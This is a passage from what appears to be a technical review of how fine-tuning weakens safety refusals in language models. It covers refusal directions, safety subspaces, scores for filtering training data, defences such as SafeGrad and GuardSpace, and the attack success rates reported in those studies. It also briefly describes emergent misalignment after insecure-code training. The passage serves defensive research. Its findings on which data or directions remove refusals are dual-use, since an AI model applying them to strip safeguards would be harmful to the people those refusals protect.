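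Refusals can evidently change a lot while a newly learned skill stays the same, but that doesn't mean refusals have their own directions. Safety and harmful examples pair similar requests with opposite replies, so their gradients should oppose each other wherever refusals are stored. The more important comparison is between safety gradients and gradients from useful training. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) also treats alignment as occupying a small subspace, as a low-rank Fisher matrix of refusals would suggest.

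### More than one refusal direction

Later, *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) used gradient descent to search for directions that control refusal, and found cones of them rather than a single direction. A cone contains every weighted sum of several perpendicular directions in which no weight is negative. A fine-tune could therefore leave the original refusal direction unchanged and still affect refusals through another.

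Wollschläger and colleagues also found that perpendicular directions aren't necessarily independent, because changing one can alter the effect of another in later layers. Their directions lowered TruthfulQA scores about 40% less than the average-difference direction did. Some of the side effects that Arditi and colleagues saw may therefore come from how they estimated the direction rather than from refusal itself.

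*The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment* reports one dominant refusal direction in Llama 3 8B and smaller ones for features such as role-playing and hypothetical stories. The smaller directions can strengthen or suppress the dominant one. According to *Minionese* (2026), which reviews this research, Zhao and colleagues found separate directions for recognising harm and for refusing. A model can therefore stop refusing a request while its activations still represent it as harmful, so measuring only one of these two directions could miss damage to the other.

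Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of harmful requests, incomplete questions and tasks the model can't do. The cosines between their directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, though a few pairs were almost perpendicular. The typical cosines are far above chance, but most of the directions start from the same average for benign requests, which raises the cosines between them. If the averages for two kinds of request are as far from each other as each is from the benign average, the three points form an equilateral triangle and the cosine is 0.5. A cosine of that size therefore isn't evidence of a shared refusal mechanism.

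The interventions by Joad and colleagues are better evidence that safety behaviour has its own place in the network. Strengthening any of the 11 directions increased refusals of harmful and benign requests at about the same rate. The choice of direction mainly affected the style of the refusal. When they suppressed the safety direction, refusals of harmful requests largely disappeared, but models still declined about 30% to 50% of the incomplete or impossible requests. They conclude that refusals share a common core, with additional features for particular kinds of refusal.

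*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) found that safety refusals also share a dominant direction with refusals due to lack of knowledge, although representations derived from safety refusals carried over to knowledge refusals better than the reverse. If the medical notes teach the model to answer questions it used to decline because it didn't know enough, its activations might shift along the refusal direction even though the notes contain nothing harmful. The developer couldn't tell from this shift whether the model had become more knowledgeable or less safe, unless they measured it on harmful requests specifically.

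### Safety weights depend on the requests used to find them

If safety has a fixed place in the weights, different sets of harmful requests should lead to the same place. Li and colleagues tested this by applying each of several published methods to ten datasets. They measured agreement as the number of components in all ten resulting regions divided by the number in at least one. They then repeated the comparison without components that also mattered to ordinary instructions.

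| Method | What it selects | Agreement | Agreement without shared components |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP | Single weights | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Wanda | Single weights | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| SafeNeuron | Neurons | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
| NLSR | LoRA weights | 0.01–0.45 | 0.001–0.09 |

The ranges cover different models and, for the first two methods, different thresholds. The tests also included SafeLayer, which selects whole layers, but it did not identify a unique set.

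These numbers are less damaging than they look, because a component counts as shared only if it appears in all ten regions. Ten regions could share 90% of their weights and still score only 0.47 if the remaining 10% were unique to each region. But the fall in the last column is important, because the components that serve only safety are the ones a developer would want to monitor. *NeuronTune* (2025) also found between 64 and 104 neurons in both its safety set and its utility set, and *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis* needs a separate category for mixed units.

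The source of the requests also affected the agreement. With SafeNeuron on one Llama model, adding a ninth dataset from the same source lowered the agreement by 3.3%, while adding one from a different source lowered it by 23.7%. When each dataset covered a single type of harm, the regions that SNIP and Wanda found agreed more if the requests were similar in meaning. The developer should therefore locate the safety weights using the kind of request the medical notes might affect, such as requests about overdoses, and shouldn't assume that a map based on cybercrime requests will work.

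### Testing the safety subspace directly

In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) compared useful and harmful training inside the same candidate subspace, which none of the studies above did. They used five models: Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.2 1B, and Qwen2.5 1.5B, 3B and 7B. They subtracted each base model's weights from those of its aligned version and took the strongest output directions of the difference as the candidate safety subspace. They also built a second kind of subspace by training base models only on safe replies.

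In the first experiment, they fine-tuned each aligned model on mathematics problems and, separately, on harmful replies. They then kept only the part of each update that fell within the candidate subspace. One control used randomly chosen directions from the same alignment update, and the other used directions from a random matrix.

The safety share grew in proportion to the number of directions kept. It was about the same for useful and harmful training, and no larger than in the controls. A developer who relied on it could not have distinguished training on mathematics problems from training on harmful replies.

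The strongest alignment directions affected behaviour more than the random ones. The next table gives the share of fine-tuning's full effect that remained with half of the directions, calculated from the scores that Ponkshe and colleagues report. For useful training, the effect is the gain in accuracy on school mathematics problems. For harmful training, it is the rise in a harmfulness score, which another language model assigned on a scale of 1 to 5. The random columns show the average of the two controls.

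| Model | Useful, strongest | Useful, random | Harmful, strongest | Harmful, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 57% | 43% | 69% | 39% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 36% | 27% | 49% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 29% | 7% | 44% | 25% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 52% | 41% | 56% | 44% |
| Llama 2 7B | 60% | 50% | 52% | 23% |

Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the model is sensitive to training of any kind in these directions. On average, though, the strongest directions preserved 23 percentage points more of the harmful effect than random ones did, but only 13 points more of the useful effect. This difference may reflect something specific to safety, but the figures for the useful effect depend on accuracy differences of only one to three points.

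The second experiment doesn't support that possibility. Ponkshe and colleagues fine-tuned the models on a mixture of 80% mathematics problems and 20% harmful examples, then removed the part of the update that lay in the candidate subspace. Harmfulness and mathematical ability fell together as they removed more directions, whereas harmfulness should have fallen faster if harmful learning were concentrated there. Removing the strongest alignment directions reduced accuracy more than removing random ones did, but it didn't reduce harmfulness any faster.

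### Which updates resemble each other

Safety might still have a subspace that the alignment update doesn't reveal. For the third experiment, Ponkshe and colleagues compared whole updates with mode subspace overlap (MSO), which extends the overlap based on principal angles to subspaces of different sizes:

$$\mathrm{MSO}=\frac{\lVert Q_V^\top Q_W\rVert_F^2}{\min(k_V,k_W)}$$

The columns of $Q_V$ and $Q_W$ are the strongest directions of two updates. Each matrix has the fewest columns ($k_V$ and $k_W$) needed to account for a chosen share of its update's squared length. The score is 1 if the subspace spanned by one matrix's columns contains the subspace spanned by the other's.

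If harmful training undid alignment along a set of safety directions, the harmful and alignment updates should be the most similar pair, but they were not in any layer of any model. The useful and harmful updates usually overlapped most, but in the models trained only on safe replies, the useful and safety updates did. All the pairs overlapped more than expected by chance.

Part of this could come from how the updates were made. The useful and harmful updates started from the same aligned weights and used the same short training recipe, while the alignment update started from the base model and came from a much longer process. Peng and colleagues found that new training tends to follow the steep directions of already trained weights, which would also make two updates from the same starting point look alike. But a shared starting point can't explain why useful updates were closer to the safety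 updates than harmful ones were, since both started from the same safety-trained weights.

The fourth experiment compared activations on mathematics problems with those on two sets of harmful prompts, using 5,000 prompts from each set. The subspaces for mathematics and harmful prompts overlapped more than expected by chance. In some cases, the subspaces for the two harmful sets overlapped less with each other than with the mathematics subspace.

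This result is evidence against a large region reserved for harmful prompts, but it is compatible with a refusal direction. MSO mostly compares the directions in which activations are largest, so it can miss a small, consistent difference between harmful and harmless prompts. Suppose that activations on both kinds of prompt vary along one axis with a standard deviation of 10, and that harmful prompts always have a value of 1 on a second axis where harmless prompts have 0. The second axis separates them perfectly but accounts for only 1% of the squared length of the harmful activations. With a threshold of 95%, MSO would exclude it and give an overlap of 1.

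Ponkshe and colleagues ruled out several other explanations. In the two models they checked, general knowledge stayed stable when they projected the updates, and refusals of benign requests stayed at 3% to 6%. The weight results also held for a model they aligned with a different method, direct preference optimisation. In the one model they examined layer by layer, no single layer separated safety from useful learning.

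### Controlling a behaviour without being reserved for it

The findings of Arditi and Ponkshe seem to conflict, but they answer different questions. A direction can be enough to control refusals even if the network also uses it for other things. For example, suppose that a network has two internal features, $h_1$ and $h_2$, and that

$$\text{refusal}=h_1,\qquad \text{mathematics}=h_1+h_2$$

Changing $h_1$ is enough to make refusals more or less likely. Training on mathematics raises $h_1$ and $h_2$ equally, so half of the squared length of this change lies along the refusal direction. The safety share would be 0.5, which looks alarming even though the training makes refusals *more* likely. Removing the component along the refusal direction would halve the gain in mathematics without protecting any safety behaviour.

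Ponkshe and colleagues also accept that researchers can find directions that strongly affect refusals in a given model, but they reject the stronger assumption behind defences such as SafeLoRA, that these directions belong to a subspace that encodes only safety and survives further training.

The refusal direction may still be useful for prediction with a better measure than the safety share, which ignores the sign of a change and treats all inputs alike. A developer could run harmful requests through an early checkpoint and measure how far their activations have moved along the direction, and which way. This could show refusals weakening before the ASR starts to rise. It could also fail if later layers start to respond differently to the same activations, or if the fine-tune acts on one of the other refusal directions.

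### Nonlinear and input-dependent separation

Ponkshe and colleagues tested only linear subspaces, so safety could still be separate in a way that their methods can't detect. For example, a network might need to refuse only requests that combine a dangerous topic with a demand for instructions. It could represent topic and demand along two directions that it also uses for chemistry homework and recipes, and refuse when both values are high. Only the combination would then be specific to safety. Li and colleagues likewise suggest that safety circuits may be distributed and depend on the input, or that other neurons may take over when someone freezes a safety region.

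Some defences use the inputs to define what they protect. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, describe GuardSpace, which records the activations $X$ that enter each layer when the aligned model processes harmful prompts. It then restricts the update so that

$$\Delta X=0$$

Fine-tuning can change how the layer responds to other inputs, but not to the recorded ones. Llama 2 7B fine-tuned on school mathematics with GuardSpace had a harmful score of 3.6% and an accuracy of 28.0%, compared with 14.4% and 26.0% with AsFT. *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a similar projection in one part of each layer.

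GuardSpace's success is consistent with the findings of Ponkshe and colleagues. They restricted the output directions of each weight matrix, using a subspace based on the alignment update, whereas GuardSpace restricts the input directions, based on harmful prompts. Protecting these directions can work even if they aren't used only for safety, as long as the model can learn the new task without them. However, GuardSpace also starts its adapters from weight components that matter little to safety, so the restriction may not explain all of its success. The restriction also guarantees an unchanged response only for the recorded prompts, and it protects against other harmful prompts only if they activate similar directions.

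The developer could therefore measure $\lVert\Delta X\rVert$ on harmful requests and divide it by the same quantity on ordinary requests. A high ratio would mean that training on the medical notes changes how the model processes harmful requests more than how it processes ordinary ones, whether or not safety behaviour has its own place in the network. The measurement needs at least a partial weight change, so it would be an early reading and not a prediction made before training. It also wouldn't show whether the model was moving towards compliance or only towards a differently worded refusal.

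## Whether training data can be ranked by the harm it does to refusals

The developer with the medical notes could also examine the data instead of the network. If some notes would push the model towards answering harmful requests, a score for each note might predict which ones, and the developer could remove the highest-scoring notes before training.

Interest in these scores grew out of a worrying result. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 7B Chat on Alpaca and Dolly, two widely used collections of everyday instructions and answers. They then gave each model 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 rate the replies. After one pass through Alpaca, the share of replies with the worst possible rating rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama 2. The increase was somewhat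 smaller for both models after training on Dolly.

Training on the same data generally weakened refusals more when the learning rate was higher or the batches were smaller, so a score computed from the data can at best rank examples for one training recipe. Benign training also consistently weakened refusals of requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning more than other refusals, so an example's rank may depend on which refusals the developer cares about.

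### Comparing each example with harmful and safe answers

He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, looked for the benign examples that weaken a model's refusals. Their gradient score starts from the dot product $g(z)\cdot g_{\text{harm}}$ between the gradient of a training example $z$ and the average gradient of a set of harmful answers. A large positive product means that training on $z$ also makes the harmful answers more likely.

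Ranking by this product alone didn't work. He and colleagues got a usable ranking only when they also subtracted the similarity to safe replies to the same harmful requests:

$$\text{contrast score}(z)=g(z)\cdot g_{\text{harm}}-g(z)\cdot g_{\text{safe}}$$

Llama 2 7B Chat was fine-tuned on 100 examples at a time. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) after fine-tuning, averaged over five runs. Before fine-tuning, the ASR was zero.

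| Data and score | Highest-scoring | Random | Lowest-scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, harmful answers only | 46.6% | 13.0% | 53.1% |
| Alpaca, contrast score | 66.5% | 13.0% | 3.8% |
| Dolly, harmful answers only | 4.9% | 8.2% | 47.9% |
| Dolly, contrast score | 53.3% | 8.2% | 17.5% |

The contrast score is how much one small step on $z$ would lower the refusal margin, divided by the learning rate. The refusal margin is the refusal's lead in log-probability over the harmful answer, and its gradient is $g_{\text{harm}}-g_{\text{safe}}$ because each loss is a negative log-probability. This isn't exact in practice, because He and colleagues rescale the gradients to equal length and use only the first ten tokens of each answer. But the margin's gradient doesn't vanish in a well-aligned model, so the score avoids the main problem with measuring gradient conflict on refusals.

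A two-dimensional example shows how the subtraction can change a ranking. The first coordinate represents whatever a harmful answer and a refusal share, such as the topic, and the second represents the decision to comply. If $g_{\text{harm}}=(1,1)$ and $g_{\text{safe}}=(1,-1)$, a training example with gradient (0.9, −0.1) scores 0.8 against harmful answers alone, which looks dangerous. Its contrast score is −0.2, because a step on it would strengthen refusals slightly more than harmful answers. He and colleagues attribute the failure of the simpler score to unidentified confounding factors, and a large shared component could be one of them.

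Even the contrast score was better at finding the worst examples than the safest ones. On Dolly, the lowest-scoring examples did more damage than random ones, although the results varied a lot between runs.

He and colleagues also ranked examples by how closely their final-layer activations resembled those of harmful examples. This worked on Alpaca but gave the wrong order on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where the ASR was 18.3% after training on the most similar examples and 47.3% after training on the least similar. The contrast score ranked the GSM8K problems correctly, with an ASR of 53.4% for the highest-scoring problems, 41.0% for random ones and 19.4% for the lowest-scoring. Training on the lowest-scoring problems reduced accuracy on new problems only slightly, to 19.2%, compared with 21.0% for each of the other two sets.

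Many of the highest-ranked Alpaca examples were lists or mathematics questions, and He and colleagues found that the format of the answers alone could change the attack success rate substantially. This is a problem for the developer because medical notes contain many lists of symptoms and drugs, so a score that depends on format might mark most of the dataset as dangerous.

### Filtering by activations

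In *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) revived the activation approach by choosing the layer more carefully. They scaled each layer's weights up and down by 10% or 20% and picked the layer where this changed the number of refusals most. An example's score is the cosine between its activation at that layer and the average activation for harmful answers, minus its cosine with the average activation for refusals.

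Training Llama 3.1 8B on the 1,000 highest-scoring Alpaca examples raised its attack success rate on one set of harmful requests from 3.5% to 39.0%. Random examples raised it to 18.5%, and the 1,000 lowest-scoring examples lowered it to zero. *DataShield* (2026), which measures how far each example shifts activations towards compliance, also reports that fine-tuning on its lowest-ranked examples made models safer than they were before.

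These comparisons use the extremes of a ranking, whereas a developer would remove the worst examples and train on everything else. The layer-aware study also tested this, removing the 2,000 highest-scoring examples from 10,000 examples of medical questions, code or mathematics. The table shows the ASR after training on the rest.

| Data and model | Random removal | Layer-aware score | Contrast score |
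|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, Llama 3 8B | 29.25% | 28.75% | 32.75% |
| Medical, Llama 3.1 8B | 11.00% | 10.25% | 20.50% |
| Medical, Qwen2.5 7B | 25.75% | 20.50% | 22.50% |
| Code, Llama 3 8B | 28.00% | 22.00% | 25.25% |
| Code, Llama 3.1 8B | 14.50% | 10.25% | 10.75% |
| Code, Qwen2.5 7B | 37.50% | 31.50% | 33.25% |
| Mathematics, Llama 3 8B | 18.75% | 18.00% | 18.00% |
| Mathematics, Llama 3.1 8B | 14.50% | 14.50% | 16.50% |
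| Mathematics, Qwen2.5 7B | 26.25% | 25.50% | 25.50% |

Filtering by the layer-aware score lowered the ASR by an average of 2.7 percentage points, which is small compared with the gaps between extremes. Five of the nine differences are below one point. Filtering by the contrast score made almost no difference on average, but it nearly doubled the ASR of Llama 3.1 on medical questions. According to the paper, filtering alone cannot fully prevent the loss of safety.

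### Filtering almost a million examples

Computing a full gradient for every example is expensive, which had kept gradient scores to small datasets. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, reduced the cost with a method called SimpleLoRIF. It computes gradients only in the last four blocks of the network, projects each layer's gradient onto a 32-by-32 matrix and approximates that matrix by the product of two vectors, $u$ and $v$. The similarity between examples $z$ and $z'$ is then a sum over layers:

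$$s(z,z')=\sum_\ell\big(u_\ell(z)\cdot u_\ell(z')\big)\big(v_\ell(z)\cdot v_\ell(z')\big)$$

The method stores only 64 numbers per layer for each example. Using a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model, it processed all 939,343 examples in Tulu 3, a public post-training dataset, in about an hour on eight GPUs. Reddy and colleagues removed the 20% of examples most similar to a collection of unsafe answers and named the rest SafeTulu.

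They trained four models on each version of the data and attacked them with GCG, which adds an optimised string of tokens to each harmful request. The table gives the average attack success rate (ASR) over three training runs.

| Model | All data | Random 20% removed | Removed by a language-model judge | Removed by contrast score | SafeTulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 52.0% | 47.3% | 46.3% | 37.0% |
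| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0% | 40.0% | 39.0% | 35.3% | 30.3% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3% | 48.0% | 46.3% | 49.0% | 41.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7% | 9.7% | 8.7% | 9.3% | 7.0% |

The paper's headline reduction of up to 22% is relative; the absolute fall for Qwen is 10.7 percentage points. SafeTulu lowered the attack success rate by 3.0 to 6.7 points against a second attack, which spreads a harmful request over several conversational turns. Scores on general knowledge, mathematics, code and medicine mostly stayed close to those of models trained on all the data.

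This is the best evidence that a gradient ranking can improve safety at a realistic scale. A small model's gradients were also good enough to filter data for larger models from other families. But it's unclear why the filter works. It compares each example only with unsafe answers, a design that failed for He and colleagues, but here it did better than the contrast score. It also removed about 40% of the examples in two Tulu 3 subsets intended to improve safety, including some outright refusals. Differences in the layers, tokens and reference answers each method uses could explain why the results differ from He and colleagues', but Reddy and colleagues did not test them separately.

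Removing more data didn't keep helping. For Llama 3.2 1B, the attack success rate fell from 38.0% to 33.7% with 10% of the data removed and 30.3% with 20% removed, then rose to 39.0% with 40% removed. A developer would have to train and test several versions to find the best cut-off.

The two filters also flag different kinds of data as risky. For Llama 3.1, 87% of the Alpaca examples with the highest layer-aware scores were point-by-point answers, and they were more than twice as long as average. In six of the eleven main subsets, the examples that SimpleLoRIF removed were clearly shorter than the ones it kept. The removed examples also more often contained simple programming tasks or failed attempts to run code, though Reddy and colleagues stress that they haven't shown that these features cause the harm.

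A separate experiment shows how much a score can depend on the model used to compute it. Fine-tuning a model on insecure code can make it misbehave broadly on unrelated topics, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Reddy and colleagues tested whether the gradients of insecure code resembled those of the harmful replies that appeared after such training. They measured this with the AUC, which here is the probability that a random insecure example scores higher than a random secure one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance.

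| Model computing the gradients | Before insecure-code training | After, with its own harmful replies | After, with the other model's replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 0.552 | 0.604 | 0.247 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.431 | 0.865 | 0.832 |

The high value for Mistral appeared only after the model had become misaligned, so it helps trace the cause of misbehaviour but does not predict it. Transfer worked in one direction but reversed the ranking in the other.

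### Similarity to the alignment data

Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, measured how similar the fine-tuning data was to the data that taught the model to refuse. Because developers seldom publish their alignment data, the researchers aligned their own models, starting from Llama 2. For each fine-tuning task, they used 1,000 or 5,000 safety examples, chosen either at random or because their final-layer activations were the most or least similar to those of the task data. Then they fine-tuned the models on Alpaca or on SAMSum, a set of conversations with summaries, and measured the share of unsafe replies to harmful requests.

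| Model, new task and number of safety examples | Most similar | Random | Least similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, Alpaca, 1,000 | 48.3% | 56.3% | 45.3% |
| 7B, Alpaca, 5,000 | 44.7% | 41.3% | 39.7% |
| 7B, SAMSum, 1,000 | 55.0% | 48.7% | 47.7% |
| 7B, SAMSum, 5,000 | 39.0% | 36.7% | 35.7% |
| 13B, Alpaca, 1,000 | 56.0% | 59.3% | 50.3% |
| 13B, Alpaca, 5,000 | 52.8% | 53.3% | 48.7% |
| 13B, SAMSum, 1,000 | 85.7% | 80.0% | 77.0% |
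| 13B, SAMSum, 5,000 | 80.3% | 76.3% | 70.0% |

The least similar safety examples gave the most durable refusals in every row, beating the most similar ones by up to 10.3 percentage points. This fits the overlap view, since refusals and ordinary answers are contradictory outputs for similar inputs.

However, damage did not rise steadily with similarity. In three of the eight rows, the random examples did more damage than the most similar ones (by 8 points in the first row), when they should have fallen between the most and least similar. The pattern also failed to hold when the new task was 100 explicitly harmful examples. With 5,000 safety examples, the 7B model produced the most unsafe replies (69.7%) when its alignment data was the least similar.

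Many of the gaps are small enough to be noise, because a share near 50% has a standard error of about 3 points with 300 requests. Also, before fine-tuning, the 13B models aligned on the most similar examples gave unsafe replies 5 to 6 points more often on average than those aligned on the least similar ones, so fine-tuning can't have caused the whole difference between them.

### When the average conflict is zero

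A developer might instead compute one number for the whole dataset, such as the cosine between its gradient and the gradient of safety training. *SafeGrad* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports this cosine for user data as the share of harmful examples grows.

| Share of harmful examples | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average cosine with the safety gradient | 0.02 | −0.05 | −0.09 | −0.13 | −0.16 |

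The cosine tracks the share of harmful data well, and companies that let customers fine-tune their models could use it to spot contaminated data. Yi and colleagues conclude from the cosine of 0.02 that purely benign data do not conflict with safety.

Benign data can still weaken refusals. The mathematics problems that He and colleagues used had an average cosine similarity of 0.01 with harmful answers, but training on 100 of them chosen at random raised the attack success rate from zero to 41%. An average can also hide conflict at individual steps. *NeuronGuard* (2026) reports that the gradients for the user's task and for safety training pointed in opposing directions in a large fraction of fine-tuning steps.

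SafeGrad is a defence that projects the user's gradient whenever it conflicts with safety, and adds a gradient from 100 safety examples. With 5% to 25% harmful data, it kept the average share of unsafe replies at 4.0%, compared with 49.4% for plain fine-tuning. Accuracy on the user's task fell only from 94.3% to 93.7%. Some of the protection must come from the added safety training, since simply mixing safety examples into the data lowered the share of unsafe replies to 22.8%.

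### Low-conflict data can still break refusals

If conflicting examples were the main cause of the damage, training only on examples with little conflict should leave refusals intact. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, using Llama 3.1 8B both as released and after extra training on 256 or about 10,000 refusals. They fine-tuned all the weights on 100 Alpaca examples, chosen either at random or for having the least conflict with safety. They ranked conflict in two ways, by similarity to harmful gradients and by Guan and colleagues' method for finding outliers in benign data.

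| Starting model | ASR before | Low conflict, harmful gradients | Low conflict, outlier method | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 6.2% | 52.7% | 66.7% | 76.2% |
| With 256 refusals | 0% | 54.2% | 61.8% | 83.0% |
| With 10,000 refusals | 0% | 54.6% | 70.6% | 63.4% |

In five of the six comparisons, the low-conflict examples did less damage than random ones. They still made the model comply with more than half of the harmful requests. Guo and colleagues conclude that gradient conflict affects how severe the damage is but isn't necessary for it.

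The test by Guo and colleagues has an important weakness because the first ranking, as they describe it, uses only similarity to harmful gradients, which He and colleagues had found could put examples in the wrong order. The contrast score might have found safer examples, since its lowest-scoring Alpaca subset left Llama 2 with an ASR of only 3.8%. The two studies used different models and judges, so their figures aren't directly comparable. The results of Guo and colleagues show that a low score on these two rankings doesn't guarantee safety, but they don't show that every ranking would fail.

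### The training method mattered more than the ranking

Guo and colleagues found a much larger difference between full fine-tuning and LoRA. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) after training on 100 or 5,000 Alpaca examples.

| Starting model | Full, 100 | LoRA, 100 | Full, 5,000 | LoRA, 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, as released | 75.4% | 2.4% | 71.2% | 44.8% |
| Llama 3.1, with 256 refusals | 85.7% | 24.5% | 74.8% | 58.8% |
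| Llama 3.1, with 10,000 refusals | 59.6% | 11.0% | 67.6% | 31.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, as released | 63.6% | 4.5% | 57.9% | 9.1% |

For the released Llama model, LoRA lowered the ASR by 73 percentage points with 100 examples, whereas choosing low-conflict data lowered it by at most 24 points. The LoRA runs also used a different learning rate and batch size, so LoRA may not have caused the whole reduction. LoRA's protection weakened considerably with more data.

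Full fine-tuning also greatly reduced the model's general ability. With only 100 examples, it lowered the released Llama model's MMLU score from 68.6% to 55.0%, while LoRA left it at 68.2%. After 5,000 examples, the fully fine-tuned model scored 28.0%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. This supports the sceptics' argument that how far a model moves matters more than how similar the tasks are. However, Guo and colleagues don't report the size of the updates, the obvious baseline.

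### Curvature and the final layer

Guo and colleagues attribute the damage to curvature. They suggest that alignment trains the network to route its representation of a harmful request towards a refusal, and that this routing depends on a few directions in the last layers. As evidence, they compute the Fisher matrix of each block of weights on harmful requests, with refusals as the target answers. Each matrix's largest eigenvalue measures how sensitive refusals are to the most damaging small change in those weights.

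Alignment lowered this eigenvalue by roughly a factor of 100 in most layers. Fine-tuning on 100 benign examples then raised it by a factor of 11.2 in the final layer's output projection. The corresponding increase in a comparison model trained on science questions was by a factor of 1.2.

The loss of refusals could itself produce this pattern, because Guo and colleagues computed the Fisher matrix on fixed refusals instead of the model's own answers. When a model gives its target token a probability $p$, the slope of $\log p$ with respect to that token's score is $1-p$. If $p$ falls from 0.95 to 0.83, the squared slope grows from 0.0025 to 0.0289, a factor of 11.6, even if nothing else in the network changes. Alignment would shrink the same quantity just by making refusals more likely. The sharpening may therefore be another measure of the damage rather than its cause, and it is visible only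 after training.

They also copied activations from the aligned model into the fine-tuned one and measured the margin between the scores of refusal words and compliance words at the start of the reply. Copying the final layer's activation restored 96.9% of the aligned model's margin. Only a normalisation step and the output matrix come after that activation, so copying it almost completely determines the first word's scores, wherever in the model the damage began. The near-complete recovery therefore doesn't show that the damage began in the final layer.

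When models had been damaged by fine-tuning on 100 benign examples, training them on 10 safety examples brought the attack success rate back to zero. Fifty safety examples were enough for models fine-tuned on 5,000 benign ones. Performance on other tasks mostly stayed stable, but scores on one reading test fell by about 11 points for a fully fine-tuned Llama model and 13 points for a fully fine-tuned Qwen model. Qi and colleagues had less success when they mixed safety examples into the fine-tuning data. With 250 to 1,000 of them added to Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo still gave fully harmful replies to about 20% to 22% of requests.

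### Severity and safety

Ranking whole datasets is harder than ranking the examples within one, because the order can change with the model. Guo and colleagues found that 100 examples from Alpaca did more damage than 100 from Dolly to the released Llama model (75.4% against 66.9%) but less to the released Qwen model (63.6% against 73.6%). The order also reversed for Llama after extra training on 10,000 refusals, to 59.6% for Alpaca and 64.5% for Dolly.

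The developer should therefore compute any score on the model they intend to train, or at least check that a smaller model ranks the notes similarly. Removing the highest-scoring notes would probably reduce the damage. But the score only compares notes with one another, and how low it must be for the model to keep refusing depends on the learning rate, the number of steps and whether all the weights can change. Even if every remaining note has a low score, the developer still has to test the fine-tuned model on harmful requests.

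## Whether updates that avoid safety directions at first stay clear of them

A score computed on the starting model describes only the start of training, because the direction of the updates can change as training continues. Even if the first gradient barely overlaps with the directions that refusals depend on, the developer with the medical notes can't conclude from this that the whole run will be safe. A simple argument about high-dimensional spaces supports that conclusion, but it ignores these changes in direction.

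### Why a random update should do little harm

Suppose that refusals depend on $d$ directions in a space of $n$ weights. A random update favours no direction, so on average it puts $1/n$ of its squared length along each axis and $d/n$ of it into the safety subspace. If the update has length $\eta$ and $F$ is the Fisher matrix for refusals, the expected damage is

$$\frac{\eta^2}{2n}\operatorname{tr}(F)$$

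to second order. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *SafeAnchor*, give figures that show how small this is. In Llama 2 7B Chat, about eight directions accounted for 90% of the Fisher matrix in each LoRA layer, and each query-projection layer had 131,072 trainable numbers. A random update would put about 0.006% of its squared length into those eight directions. If they were equally steep and all the others flat, it would do 1/16,384 of the damage of an equally long update inside the subspace.

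The argument works only if safety degrades fastest along the safety directions. But Yang, Zhang and colleagues, who developed AsFT, define an alignment direction as the difference in weights between an aligned and an unaligned model, and they observed that moving perpendicular to it quickly compromises safety, while moving along it largely preserves safety. A developer who removed this direction from every update would therefore keep the part that compromises safety.

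Peng and colleagues found that real updates in image classifiers concentrate on the old task's steep directions from the first step, rather than pointing in random directions. Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues proved that under a squared-error objective, fine-tuning on a few examples must cause at least some minimum change elsewhere. This minimum depends on the overlap between tangent spaces (the spaces of output gradients behind the neural tangent kernel).

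These two results concern overlap that exists from the start. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer et al., February 2026) makes the stronger claim that safety can fail even when the first update almost completely avoids the safety directions.

### How the path can turn

Let $\theta^*$ be the aligned model's weights, $g$ the gradient of the fine-tuning loss, and $P$ the projection onto the $d$ steepest directions of $F$, which has eigenvalues $\lambda_1\ge\lambda_2\ge\dots$. Springer and colleagues define the Alignment Instability Condition by three properties at $\theta^*$.

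| Property | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Low-rank sensitivity | The safety skill is steep in a few directions and almost flat in the rest | $\lambda_d\ge\lambda$ and $\sum_{j>d}\lambda_j\le\varepsilon$ |
| Initial orthogonality | The first step almost avoids the steep directions | $\lVert Pg\rVert\le\varepsilon$ |
| Curvature coupling | The path bends towards them | $\lVert F^{1/2}P\,\nabla g\,g\rVert\ge\gamma$ |

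Here $\nabla g$ is the Hessian of the new task's loss, whereas the basic curvature view uses only the Hessian of the old task's loss.

The derivation treats training as a smooth flow, $\dot\theta=-g(\theta)$, where the time $t$ is roughly the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. Differentiating once more gives the acceleration, $\ddot\theta=-\nabla g\,\dot\theta=\nabla g\,g$. To second order, the path is therefore

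$$\theta(t)-\theta^*=-t\,g+\frac{t^2}{2}\nabla g\,g+O(t^3)$$

The first term almost misses the safety subspace, by initial orthogonality. The second need not. Weighting the part inside the subspace by the curvature gives

$$\lVert F^{1/2}P(\theta(t)-\theta^*)\rVert\;\ge\;\frac{\gamma}{2}t^2-\sqrt{\lambda_1}\,\varepsilon\,t-O(t^3)$$

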